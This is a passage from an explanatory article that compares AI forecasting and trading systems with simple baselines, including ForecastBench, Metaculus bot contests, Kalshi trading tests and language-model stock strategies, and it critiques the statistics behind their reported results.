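The second possibility matters when judging a blend, because if prices are too extreme, mixing in almost any more cautious forecast will help, even a constant 50%. Recalibrating the price using earlier markets would give a tougher baseline, and a blend that still beat it would be better evidence that the AI's forecast added new information.

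The AIA Forecaster's gain over the market price was about 4%. The 95% interval for its weight was 0.12 to 0.47, so it probably did contribute, though five forecasts on the same market are not independent. ForecastBench's simple models, most of which could not search, added almost nothing to the price.

On the 76 ForecastBench market questions, the blend gave the AI a weight of 0.87 and scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI's 0.075. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added no information there, but the AI had already seen the price, so the result only shows that adding it a second time did not help. Estimating the weight from so few questions also introduces some error.

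The same arithmetic explains why the AIA Forecaster and the next system average several runs. The averaged forecast's Brier score equals the runs' mean Brier score minus the variance of their forecasts around the average. Averaging ten runs lowered the AIA Forecaster's score on ForecastBench from 0.118 to 0.114, which implies that individual runs' forecasts typically differed from their average by about 6 percentage points.

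### BLF against a baseline with no AI

*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compares a search-based system called BLF with a baseline that combines the market price with base rates. Its author is the computer scientist Kevin Murphy, not the meteorologist who wrote about Finley. The backtest used 400 ForecastBench questions from two rounds in autumn 2025, half of them market questions and half dataset questions.

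BLF uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and takes up to ten steps per question. At each step it can search, read a page or fetch data, and it updates a short record containing a probability, the evidence on each side and open questions. It does this five times for each question, averages the results and recalibrates them.

One development question asked whether the WorldAtlas website would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Four of the five runs gave too little weight to the fact that the site's maps are fixed images that someone has to edit by hand. The other run took this into account and finished at 28%, while the average was 57%. The answer was "no", so that run beat the average, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would be best.

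On dataset questions, the baseline assigns a 99% chance that a swimming record will stand, 58% that a share price will rise, and 0% that conflict in a country will increase tenfold. Four leading entrants, Cassi, Grok 4.20, Foresight-32B and GPT-5, did not significantly beat its overall score of 69.9 on the Brier Index. GPT-5 finished 0.3 points above the baseline.

BLF beat the baseline overall, but Murphy's estimate of the gain has changed. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Murphy reported a score of 73.8 for BLF and called it the only method that significantly beat the price on market questions. In the later version, retitled *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, BLF scores 73.3. Its overall lead of 3.4 points is still significant, but its lead of 2.3 points on market questions could be due to chance.

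| Forecast on the 200 market questions | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| BLF without the price | 77.1 | 0.052 |
| Market price | 81.5 | 0.034 |
| BLF with the price, before recalibration | 84.2 | 0.025 |
| BLF with the price, recalibrated (first version) | 85.2 | 0.022 |
| BLF with the price, recalibrated (later version) | 83.8 | 0.026 |

BLF's forecasts from its own research were clearly worse than the market price, but BLF with the price scored better than the price alone. The AIA Forecaster's blend showed the same pattern, except that in BLF the language model itself combined the research with the price. Search was essential to BLF's research on market questions. Without search or the price, its score fell from 77.1 to 68.7.

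The significant part of BLF's lead comes from dataset questions, where it scored 62.7 and the baseline 58.3. However, this baseline gives the same probability to every question about a share price, and a single probability to all questions about economic statistics from a given source. BLF can look up the past values of each series and use simple statistical models.

For one source, which includes questions about temperatures, BLF replaces the language model with a nearest-neighbor method, which looks for similar past cases. Murphy chose this because the language model handled seasonal data badly. In the first version's tests, removing BLF's data tools lowered its score on dataset questions by 2.8 points, while removing web search lowered it by only 0.7, which could be chance. Much of the lead over the "no-AI" baseline may therefore come from ordinary statistics. Comparing BLF with a baseline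 that used the same statistical models would show how much the language model adds.

The recalibration may also make BLF look slightly better than it is. Murphy recalibrated each forecast using a fit to all the others in the test, which could include forecasts about the same question for a different date. The later version acknowledges this, and also warns that limiting a data series to earlier dates does not undo later revisions to those figures, the problem that had inflated Google's COVID-19 results.

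Murphy had one model remove search results that contained information from after the forecast date, and a second model check its work on the first round. The second model flagged 21 (1.5%) of the 1,377 remaining results. Because BLF reads many results for each question, those 21 affected 14 (18%) of the 76 questions for which it searched the web.

A version of BLF that could search the present-day web scored 91.1 on market questions, equivalent to a Brier score of 0.008. If leaks had helped BLF as much as that access did on 18% of the market questions, they would have lowered its Brier score by about 0.003, more than a third of its 0.008 lead over the market price. The true effect is probably smaller, since some flags were false alarms and a leaked page may not reveal the answer. Murphy says the backtest does not establish how well BLF would forecast live events.

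## Metaculus bots against professionals, the crowd and a one-prompt bot

Contests to forecast future events avoid the leaks that make backtests hard to trust. The forecasting site Metaculus has run such contests for AI bots since July 2024. It now calls the series FutureEval, and developers compete for $175,000 a year in prizes, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. The bots can be compared with a team of professional forecasters, the site's crowd forecast, and simple bots that Metaculus runs on a single prompt. The best bots lost badly to the professionals in early 2025 but were almost level with them by spring 2026.

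### How the contests work

The first contest had more than 300 yes-or-no questions. Metaculus explains that each stayed open for 24 hours and that only a bot's last forecast counted. By spring 2026, a new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after 90 minutes, which left developers little time to step in. That season, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

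Ten professionals answered a random third of the same questions. Metaculus picks them for their record on the site and for explaining their forecasts clearly. In spring 2026 they had three days per question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots and professionals answer the same questions at the same time, whereas ForecastBench's claim of parity relied on human forecasts from 2024.

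Metaculus doesn't let the bots and the professionals see each other's forecasts. This prevents direct copying. However, some questions also run on the main site, and a bot that searches the web might find a crowd forecast or a betting price for a similar event.

The timing gives the bots a small advantage. They forecast in the last 90 minutes of the three days that professionals have to answer, and Metaculus scores the forecasts that stand when the question closes. A professional who answers on the first day and never updates is scored on a forecast based on older news.

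### The head-to-head score and the peer score

Both of the contest's scores depend on the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. The head-to-head score compares two forecasters or teams:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Suppose the professionals give a company an 80% chance of going public by a certain date, and the bots give it 70%. If the company goes public by then, the bots score 100 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) = −13.4. If it doesn't, the bots score 100 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 40.5, because they gave that outcome a 30% chance and the professionals gave it 20%.

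The bots' expected score is −2.6 if the true chance is 80% and 2.8 if it is 70%. A skill difference worth two or three points is therefore hard to detect when a single question can move the score by 13 to 41 points.

The peer score makes the same comparison with every other entrant and takes the average. The table adds a third forecaster, who says 40%.

| Forecast | Peer score if the company goes public | Peer score if it doesn't |
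|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.3 | −75.2 |
| 70% | 21.3 | −14.4 |
| 40% | −62.6 | 89.6 |

Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so a forecaster earns more points for the same forecasts against weak rivals than against strong ones.

Unlike the Brier score, these scores have no worst possible value, and one confident mistake can lower a team's score a lot. If an event doesn't happen, a team that gave it 99% scores −230 against a team that gave it 90%. Over a season of 99 shared questions, that mistake alone would lower the team's average by 2.3 points.

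### Six seasons against the professionals

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score in each season with a professional team. The last column converts that score into the typical difference between the probabilities the bots and the professionals gave the actual outcome.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | p-value | Bots' probability compared with professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
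| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 0.49 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.935 | 0.3% lower |

The first four rows come from Metaculus's review of its own research. Metaculus reports a one-sided p-value of 0.247 for spring 2026. The table shows double that value, to match the two-sided p-value Wilson gives for the summer. The summer interval is an estimate based on Wilson's p-value.

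The bots' scores got worse during the first year even though the bots were probably improving. In its report on April–June 2025, Metaculus follows a simple bot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout. That bot fell from 4th of 55 in the first season to 82nd of 96 in the fourth, which suggests that its rivals had improved a lot. But the professionals also learned to work as a team, and in January 2025 Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions, which the bots handled badly.

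The early teams also differed in size. Metaculus says it compared the median forecast of ten professionals with that of nine bots in the first season, but with the forecasts of only one bot in the second. A median forecast is usually more accurate than a typical individual forecast, so the second season's format favored the professionals.

The bots' average score rose by 18.8 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026. That is four times the standard error of the change, much too large to be luck. The bots improved on all three question types, from −14.8 to −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, from −32.9 to −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and from −23.2 to 3.5 on numeric questions. Spring 2026 had fewer multiple-choice questions, but this explains little of the change. With the spring's mix of questions, the 2025 scores would have averaged −18.7 instead of −20.0.

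### What a gap near zero shows

As with ForecastBench, a high p-value does not show that the two sides are equally good. The summer result is compatible with a 6-point lead for either the professionals or the bots.

The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its wider interval makes it weaker evidence that the teams are close. If Metaculus had decided in advance to call any true gap under 5 points a practical tie, the spring interval would have barely fit within that limit, but the summer interval would have exceeded it.

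If the true gap was the same in both seasons, combining the two results gives an estimate of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. That rules out a gap like those of 2025, but settling who is ahead would take far more questions. If scores vary as much as they did in spring, a true lead of 1.25 points would need about 850 shared questions to reach two standard errors, which is more than eight seasons' worth.

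The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, which would be unlikely if each question were a fair coin toss. But a forecaster can win most questions and still score worse on average. In the company example, if the true chance is 70%, the professionals' forecast of 80% wins 70% of the time, but its larger losses outweigh its wins. In spring, many of the bots' wins were also by larger margins than the professionals' wins.

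Someone who buys forecasts may care less about the remaining gap between bots and professionals than about the cost. The top 15 prize winners in autumn 2025 spent about $1.40 per question on their bots, while the professional benchmark takes ten people. The professionals may use AI tools in their research, so a tie would not show that people without AI forecast as well as the bots.

### Ten bots or all of them

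The near tie applies only to the median of the ten best bots, which scored −0.26 in summer 2026. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 that season, giving the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did. In spring the top bot scored −4.5 on its own, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse.

Metaculus ranks the bots on the questions that the professionals did not answer, then tests the top ten on the shared questions. If it chose the ten by their results on the shared questions, it would be selecting partly for luck, and their score would be too high.

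Comparing ten selected bots with ten selected professionals is reasonable, since Metaculus chose both groups for their past results. The score of the whole field of bots is a less useful measure of what AI can do, because Metaculus runs dozens of them itself to compare language models, including older and weaker ones. Adding more of these weaker bots would lower the field's score even if the best systems stayed the same.

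### Teams and individuals

Professionals led the bots more clearly as individuals than as a team. In April–June 2025, all ten professionals beat every bot on the shared questions. In spring 2026, nine of the ten did, although the professional and bot teams nearly tied. By summer, four professionals beat every bot, and professionals held six of the top ten places.

Combining forecasts may have helped the bots more than the professionals. Each bot worked without seeing the others' forecasts, so taking the median could cancel some of their separate mistakes. The professionals had already read one another's forecasts and comments, so each professional's forecast partly reflected the whole team's work. The individual ranking is therefore somewhat unfair to the bots, and it would be fairer to compare a single bot with professionals working alone.

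The ranking also favors bots that answer more questions, because it adds up points over all questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 spring questions and came 15th. Its average of 23.2 points per question would have placed it fifth, though the interval around that average runs from 11 to 35.

### Which questions the contests ask

Every question resolves within a few months, so these contests cannot show how well bots forecast several years ahead, where Tetlock found that even good forecasters do little better than chance. The contests mostly measure skill at quickly finding and weighing recent information, where reading fast helps most.

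Numeric questions can also favor bots for reasons unrelated to forecasting skill. For example, the number of aircraft Airbus will deliver must be a whole number. A developer can program a bot to put all its probability on whole numbers, while people set a smooth curve on a screen. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem. In spring, numeric questions were the only type on which bots led, and the sample was small.

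### The one-prompt bot as a baseline

A scaffold is a program that runs searches, prompts a language model and combines its answers. It should beat the same model used simply. Metaculus provides a baseline for this comparison by running many models with the same prompt of about 30 lines. Each bot usually searches for news once, forecasts five times and submits a combined answer. The prompt includes instructions to consider how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about, along with a reminder that the world changes slowly most of the time.

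The table shows the best place of any one-prompt bot in each bot contest.

| Season | Model | Place |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | GPT-4o | 4th of 55 |
| October–December 2024 | o1-preview | 6th of 44 |
| January–March 2025 | o1 | 1st of 45 |
| April–June 2025 | o3 | 2nd of 96 |
| Autumn 2025 | – | 14th of 134 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 18th of 173 |

In the first four seasons, almost all the developers who built more elaborate bots would have scored higher by running Metaculus's prompt on the best available model. Many used weaker models, partly because of cost. For example, few used o3 in April–June 2025, and the one-prompt bot that ran on it came second. By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 developers who answered a survey were using a leading model. Metaculus concluded that scaffolds make a much larger difference once everyone uses a leading model.

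In that autumn contest, the top five scaffolded bots using GPT-5 beat the plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer points per question, which means they gave the actual outcome about 5–12% more probability. Metaculus estimates that newer models add about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold improves scores by roughly as much as nine months of progress in the models.

This is the contests' best evidence that scaffolds help, but it probably overstates the gain somewhat. The five were selected for their high scores in the same contest, so some of their lead is likely luck. They may also have used much more computation, since prize winners made about 28 calls to language models per question, compared with 7 for other entrants.

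More computation can improve a bot's forecasts even without a better scaffold. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight models at a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher one. GPT-5.1 gained 6.8 points, which is within the range of the autumn gains from scaffolds. So a fair baseline for a scaffold is a one-prompt bot with the same model, the same reasoning setting and a similar budget.

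The one-prompt bots' lower places in spring 2026 are weaker evidence that scaffolds help, because the models differed. The best one-prompt bot used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered the spring survey used the newer GPT-5.4. On the other hand, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots that season, and picking the best one after seeing the results makes the baseline look stronger than one chosen beforehand.

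The surveys also give weak evidence about which parts of a scaffold matter. In autumn 2025, bots that drew on more sources of research tended to score higher. Six of the top 15 winners (40%) calculated base rates explicitly, compared with one of the other winners (7%), but these counts are small. In the spring survey, Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots and found none significantly linked to performance after correcting for the number of tests.

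### The crowd forecast and the Metaculus Cups

Metaculus's crowd forecast is the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. It is a strong baseline, with an average peer score of 14.8 against the site's users, and it has ranked among the site's top ten forecasters in every two-year period since 2016. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot contest, averaged 18.9 against other bots, many of them weak, so its higher score does not mean that it beat the crowd.

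A separate leaderboard scores one-prompt bots on most of the site's open questions. In May 2026, these bots scored close to the crowd forecast but about 16 points below the professionals. Metaculus extended the trend and projected that the one-prompt bots would overtake the professionals around June 2027. The scaffolded bots' spring results suggest that the best complete systems were already much closer to the professionals.

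Bots and people also compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with new questions every week. One-prompt bots have done respectably in it, though they rank higher relative to all entrants than to regular participants.

| Cup | One-prompt bot's place among all entrants | Place among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
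| Autumn 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The spring 2026 bot ranked in the top 3% of all entrants but in the lower half of active entrants. Most entrants answered too few questions to collect many points.

Scaffolded bots have done better. A bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On August 20, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these performances to exhibition results and says they don't prove that bots are as good as human forecasters.

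Luck can strongly affect the rankings in a single Cup. On the questions shared with the professionals in spring, GreeneiBot2's score had a standard deviation of about 30 points per question. If scores in a Cup vary as much, the total for a forecaster who answers fifty questions would have a standard deviation of about 210 points from luck alone. In August, laertes led the person in second place by 40 points and the bot in fifth place by 128.

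## AI traders against holding cash or an index

The Metaculus contests score bots' probabilities, so a bot never has to decide how much money to risk. Some researchers have gone further and let language models trade. The baselines for a trader require no forecasts. On a prediction market, the simplest is to hold cash and earn nothing. With shares, it is buy-and-hold, which means buying at the start of the test and selling at the end. An investor can do this with the same shares the AI trades or with an index fund, which holds shares in every company in an index such as the S&P 500.

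### How a better forecast can lose money

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a bill passes. Some traders offer to sell it at 62 cents and others to buy it at 58, so the midpoint implies a 60% chance. An AI forecasts 63%, which is the true chance. Its expected Brier score is slightly better than the market's.

The forecaster buys at 62 cents. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, give Kalshi's fee for accepting an existing offer:

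Fee per contract = 0.07 × P × (1 − P)

Here P is the price in dollars, so the fee is 1.65 cents. The contract costs 63.65 cents in total and is worth 63 cents on average, so the forecaster loses an average of 0.65 cents per contract even though it is more accurate than the market. If it sells at 58 cents before the vote, it loses the 4-cent difference between the buying and selling prices and pays a second fee. Buying and selling then costs 7.4 cents in total, or about 12% of the money it put in.

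Bad bet sizes can turn even a large advantage into a loss. Suppose the true chance is 70%, the total cost is still 63.65 cents, and the forecaster makes 20 such bets in a row, winning 14 and losing 6. If it stakes half its money each time, $1,000 shrinks to about $530. If it stakes 17.5%, $1,000 grows to about $1,200. The second figure comes from the Kelly formula, which gives the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run:

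Share of money to stake = (probability − cost) ÷ (1 − cost)

Bürgi and colleagues collected more than 300,000 Kalshi contract prices from 2021 to April 2025 and found an average return of about −20%. Buyers who accepted an existing offer lost 31.5% on average, and those who posted their own offer and waited lost 9.6%. Contracts that cost less than 10 cents lost over 60%, while those above 50 cents made a small gain.

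These averages give a 5-cent contract the same weight as a 95-cent one. When returns are weighted by money, traders as a group break even before fees, because one trader's gain is another's loss, and do worse than cash after fees. In the same data, people who posted offers for contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, which suggests a tougher baseline than cash, though Kalshi has since begun to charge them fees too.

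### Prediction Arena

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its holdings and its recent results. It could search the web and keep notes before it traded. No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market. From February 9, the models also traded real money on Polymarket.

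| Model | Kalshi return, 57 days | Kalshi trades | Settled Kalshi positions won | Polymarket return, four weeks | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 0% | 0 | – | 0% | 0 |
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 31% | −0.1% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | −20.0% | 424 | 52% | −1.9% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48% | −0.4% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41% | −2.7% | 86 |
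| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 29% | −1.8% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15% | 0% | 0 |

All six models did worse on Kalshi than holding cash, losing about $14,400 of their combined $60,000. The share of positions won is a poor guide to profit because it ignores the price paid. GLM-4.7, for example, lost the least money but won only 31% of its settled positions.

Trading costs probably explain part of the losses. The models accepted existing offers, which is the expensive way to trade on Kalshi, and the gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents. They also closed 51–83% of their positions before the outcome was known, so they crossed that gap twice on those trades. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that costs and unfilled orders make it hard to isolate forecasting skill.

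The Kalshi test was also narrow. The models could trade only 29 series of markets, and between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions concerned the weather, such as the next day's high temperature in New York. Weather models are very accurate a few days ahead, and rival traders can use them. Because the six models traded mostly on the same subject, their losses are closer to one repeated failure than to six independent ones.

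On Polymarket, where the models could search the whole exchange for markets, they lost only 1.1% on average. That average includes Grok 4.1 Fast, which never traded. The other five lost 1.4%. Zhang and colleagues can't say whether the models chose better markets or found better prices there. A simpler explanation is that they bet less, which left less of their money at risk. Together they made about 17 trades a day on Polymarket, compared with 51 on Kalshi.

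Zhang and colleagues report an average Kalshi loss of 22.6% over the same four weeks, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The average account was down 13.8% by February 14 and 24.0% by March 9, so it lost about 12% of its remaining value between those dates. A 22.6% loss would require the average account to have held nearly all its starting value on February 9 and then lost 12% in five days. The true gap between the platforms is probably smaller than reported, but still large.

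A single model's result depends heavily on the date the test ends. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on February 6, after 17 days of correct calls on weather and financial markets, and would have easily beaten cash if the test had ended then. Five days later it lost 9% in one session, when several related bets settled against it.

Four newer models then traded simulated money for three days. Their Polymarket returns ranged from +6.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to −10.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three days is far too short a period to rank them, and the simulation filled every order, although real orders often go unfilled because no one takes the other side. Developers have since released stronger models, and all ten models tested used only basic tools, so Prediction Arena is weak evidence about the specialized systems that now lead forecasting contests.

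A trader that picks contracts at random is another useful baseline. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four Kalshi events with realistic fees. GPT-4.1 nano, a small, older OpenAI model, lost 2.8% of its money, while the random trader lost 0.1%. However, the model lost more only because it traded more. It bought 2,077 contracts and lost an average of 5.3 cents per contract, while the random trader bought 83 and lost an average of 6.2 cents. A simple rule that buys after an unusually large price drop and sells after an unusually large rise gained 1.7%, nearly all of it on one Bitcoin event.

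### One set of forecasts, five trading rules

A trading result depends on both how good the forecasts are and how well the trader bets on them. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two by applying five betting rules to forecasts that their trading agent had already made on Polymarket.

| Trading rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast that favored a bet | 58 | −10.7% |
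| The same bets, with larger stakes for larger disagreements with the price | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 wherever the disagreement exceeded 5 percentage points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 on bets that passed checks on data, confidence, liquidity and exposure | 42 | −4.7% |
| Bets that passed those checks, each staking up to a quarter of the Kelly amount | 42 | +15.9% |

The same forecasts thus produced results ranging from a ruinous loss to a substantial profit. Their Brier score on resolved markets was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that always saying 50% would have scored (lower is better). A profit over a few dozen trades is therefore weak evidence that a system forecasts well.

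Betting more on larger disagreements did so badly because a large disagreement with a busy market often means the forecaster is wrong. In one case the agent gave an 82% chance that oil would not reach $100 by the end of March 2026, when the market price implied 35%. Under the full Kelly formula, the agent would have staked 72.5% of its money on that forecast. Staking a quarter of the formula's amount, with a cap on each stake, limits the loss when the forecast is wrong.

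The 15.9% gain has a 95% interval from 3.8% to 30.0%, calculated as if the trades were independent, although several of the agent's candidate markets concerned the same events. Wang and colleagues valued unresolved positions at their current prices. They also ran a larger test of 132 trades with equal stakes, which returned 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to 16.1%. That result is compatible with no profit, and because the stakes were equal, it doesn't test the sizing rule that produced the 15.9% gain.

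### The M6 competition

The stock market is harder to beat than most prediction markets because investors put far more money into trading on pricing errors. Even one day ahead, it is hard to forecast the level of the S&P 500 more accurately than by assuming it won't change. But an investor only needs to know which shares will do better than others, and Spyros Makridakis designed the sixth of his forecasting competitions around predicting that.

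*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest of 12 four-week rounds, starting in March 2022. It covered 50 large US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares. In each round, every team gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in the top fifth of the 100, the second fifth and so on. Each team also submitted a portfolio, which the organizers judged on return adjusted for risk.

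The forecasting baseline gives each asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth. Climatology likewise gives each fifth a 20% chance in the AI Weather Quest. The baseline is perfectly calibrated because exactly 20 of the 100 assets must land in each fifth. Makridakis and colleagues report that 23% of teams beat it, but it is unclear whether they mean all teams or only the top ones. If they mean only the top ones, the share of all teams was probably even lower.

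Good forecasts did not reliably lead to good investments. The best forecasters built relatively inefficient portfolios, and the best investors submitted less accurate forecasts. Among the top teams, forecasting rank explained about 10% of the variation in investment rank. However, one year is a short test of investing, and a few large positions can decide a portfolio's result even when the other forecasts are good.

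Makridakis and colleagues use Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, to illustrate the problem. It beat the S&P 500 by a wide margin from 1965 to 2002, but the two did not differ significantly from 2003 to 2022. Someone who looks at the whole period sees a company that has beaten the index for 58 years, because the early gains dominate the total.

### Language-model strategies against buy-and-hold

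Researchers who let language models trade shares have often reported large gains, but their tests were very small. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier systems tested for between three months and two years, several of them on fewer than ten shares. Li, Kim and colleagues built a program called FINSABER to repeat such tests on more shares and over longer periods.

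They began with four well-known shares from October 2022 to April 2023, a period in which a system called FinMem had done well. FinMem and a second system, FinAgent, use a language model to choose each day whether to buy, sell or hold. The table gives the total return on each share, with a simple average in the last column. ARIMA is a standard statistical model that forecasts a series from its own past.

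| Strategy | Tesla | Netflix | Amazon | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | −20.5% | 43.1% | −13.3% | 21.2% | 7.6% |
| FinMem, as first reported | 61.8% | 36.4% | 4.9% | 23.3% | 31.6% |
| FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o | 5.3% | 16.2% | −20.1% | 12.8% | 3.6% |
| FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o mini | 19.9% | 32.5% | 2.8% | −7.1% | 12.0% |
| FinAgent, rerun with GPT-4o | 27.4% | 25.7% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 15.5% |
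| FinAgent, rerun with GPT-4o mini | 29.1% | 7.5% | 11.8% | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| ARIMA | 15.0% | 23.8% | −4.8% | 44.8% | 19.7% |

FinMem's reported gain of 62% on Tesla shrank to 5% or 20% in the reruns. Three of the four reruns still beat buy-and-hold on average, but none beat ARIMA. The reruns were also helped by falls in Tesla and Amazon over the period, since any strategy that held cash for some of the time would have looked good on those two shares.

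Li, Kim and colleagues then extended the tests to two decades and more than 100 shares, and the reported advantages shrank or vanished. The language models took too little risk when the market rose, missing gains an index fund would have made, and took too much when it fell, losing heavily. Their training data probably covered many of these years, which should have helped them, so the result is stronger evidence against these strategies than a similar result on new data would be. However, the systems tested were built on models from 2024, and stronger models might do better.

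The longer test also includes companies that later failed or left the stock exchange. Leaving them out causes survivorship bias, because a researcher who picks today's famous companies already knows that they prospered. Li, Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies that estimate the distortion at 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year. The bias also raises the return of buy-and-hold, so it makes an AI strategy look profitable but not necessarily better than the baseline.

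A live test avoids the risk that the outcome was already in the model's training data. *Profit Mirage*, a paper Sury describes in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, found that the returns of language-model strategies collapse when the test covers a period after the training data ends. The best strategies lost at least half of their performance.

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favorable live results. The researchers ran four trading agents, each with five language models, on two shares and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025. They conclude that such agents "consistently outperform" buy-and-hold, but their table does not support this.

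| Asset | Buy-and-hold | Best of the 20 combinations | Combinations that beat buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 46.9% | 40.8% | 0 |
| BioMarin, a drug company | −6.9% | 23.7% | 16 |
| Bitcoin | 0.7% | 5.0% | 2 |
| Ethereum | 18.6% | 39.7% | 5 |

Only 23 of the 80 results beat buy-and-hold, and 16 of these were on the one asset that fell. Another five were on Ethereum, all from a single agent that earned the same return with every language model. An investor who split money equally among the four assets and held them would have gained 14.8%. The best of the 20 combinations of agent and language model would have gained 10.7%, even before trading costs.

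The agents look better when the comparison accounts for risk, usually with the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above that of cash by how much returns fluctuate. One agent's ratio on Tesla was 6.5, against 6.0 for holding the share, and its largest fall from a peak was 4.4% instead of 6.3%. An investor might accept a slightly lower return for smaller fluctuations, but this was the best of 20 combinations on one share over two months.

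Investment funds provide a longer record with real money. Morningstar's *Can AI predict future stock returns?* summarizes a study of funds that pick shares with machine learning. Their performance was statistically indistinguishable from the market in 25 of 26 months. They beat funds run by people because they traded less, replacing 31% of their holdings while the human-run funds replaced 72%. They therefore paid less in trading costs, as index funds also do.

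AI traders can look far better in simulations of past markets. Stanford's business school reports a simulation in which an AI analyst multiplied a fund's returns sixfold over 30 years but, as the article notes, one team had a modern tool that none of its rivals had. When many traders have the same tool, the profit shrinks. *Profitability of Machine Learning Models in Forecasting the S&P 500 Index* found that the best of 15 model types would have earned up to 24% a year above normal returns from 1970 to 1987, but only 9% from 1988 to 2024. Both figures ignore trading costs. For a model that trades every day, a cost of 0.036% a day would cancel the 9%.

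### Profits reported by AI forecasting firms

Although most of these results are discouraging, two firms reported large profits in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that Preseen's founder described turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25%. The blog's author believes both accounts but shows no records for either.

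Luck alone is a poor explanation for the Kalshi profit, if the figures are complete. In a series of fair bets, the chance of multiplying your money 57,000 times is at most 1 in 57,000, and fees make it smaller. But the multiple exaggerates the bot's skill, because a lucky tenfold gain in the first week, when only $35 was at stake, would multiply everything that came afterward. The founder also said that the bot could not repeat this growth with the $2 million, because it had already taken most of the easy money and similar bots had begun to compete for it. The $2 million is therefore a better guide than the growth rate to what the system can earn. A reader would still need to know whether anyone added money along the way.

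In *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?*, FutureSearch reports that it forecast the finances of every company in the S&P 500 on August 5, 2025. It then built a paper portfolio, with no real money, that bet on the companies it considered most undervalued and against those it considered most overvalued. By May 2026 the portfolio had beaten the index, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 and an annualized gain of 21% after adjusting for the market's movements.

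A Sharpe ratio of 3.1 over about nine months means the return was roughly 2.7 standard errors above zero. A portfolio chosen without skill would do that well about once in 300 attempts. This is good evidence of skill if FutureSearch tested only one portfolio and would have published the result whether it was good or bad.

Most stories about profitable traders become public only because the trader succeeded, so a reader needs more than the reported profit to judge them. Suppose 1,000 people run trading bots with no skill, and each bot has a 1% chance of doubling its money in six months. About ten bots will succeed. Their owners will talk to journalists and start companies, while the others quietly close their accounts.

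- The results of every account and strategy the firm has run, including those it closed, with all deposits and withdrawals.
- The risk taken, including the largest fall from a peak and the share of the money in related bets.
- The return after all costs. For a portfolio that bets against shares, these include the cost of borrowing them. They also include the AI itself. FutureSearch puts one analysis of the S&P 500 at $10,000 or more, which is 10% of a $100,000 portfolio but only 0.1% of a $10 million one.
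- A comparison over the same dates with a baseline of similar risk. That is an index fund for someone who owns shares, and cash for a portfolio like FutureSearch's, whose bets for and against shares largely cancel out the market's movements.

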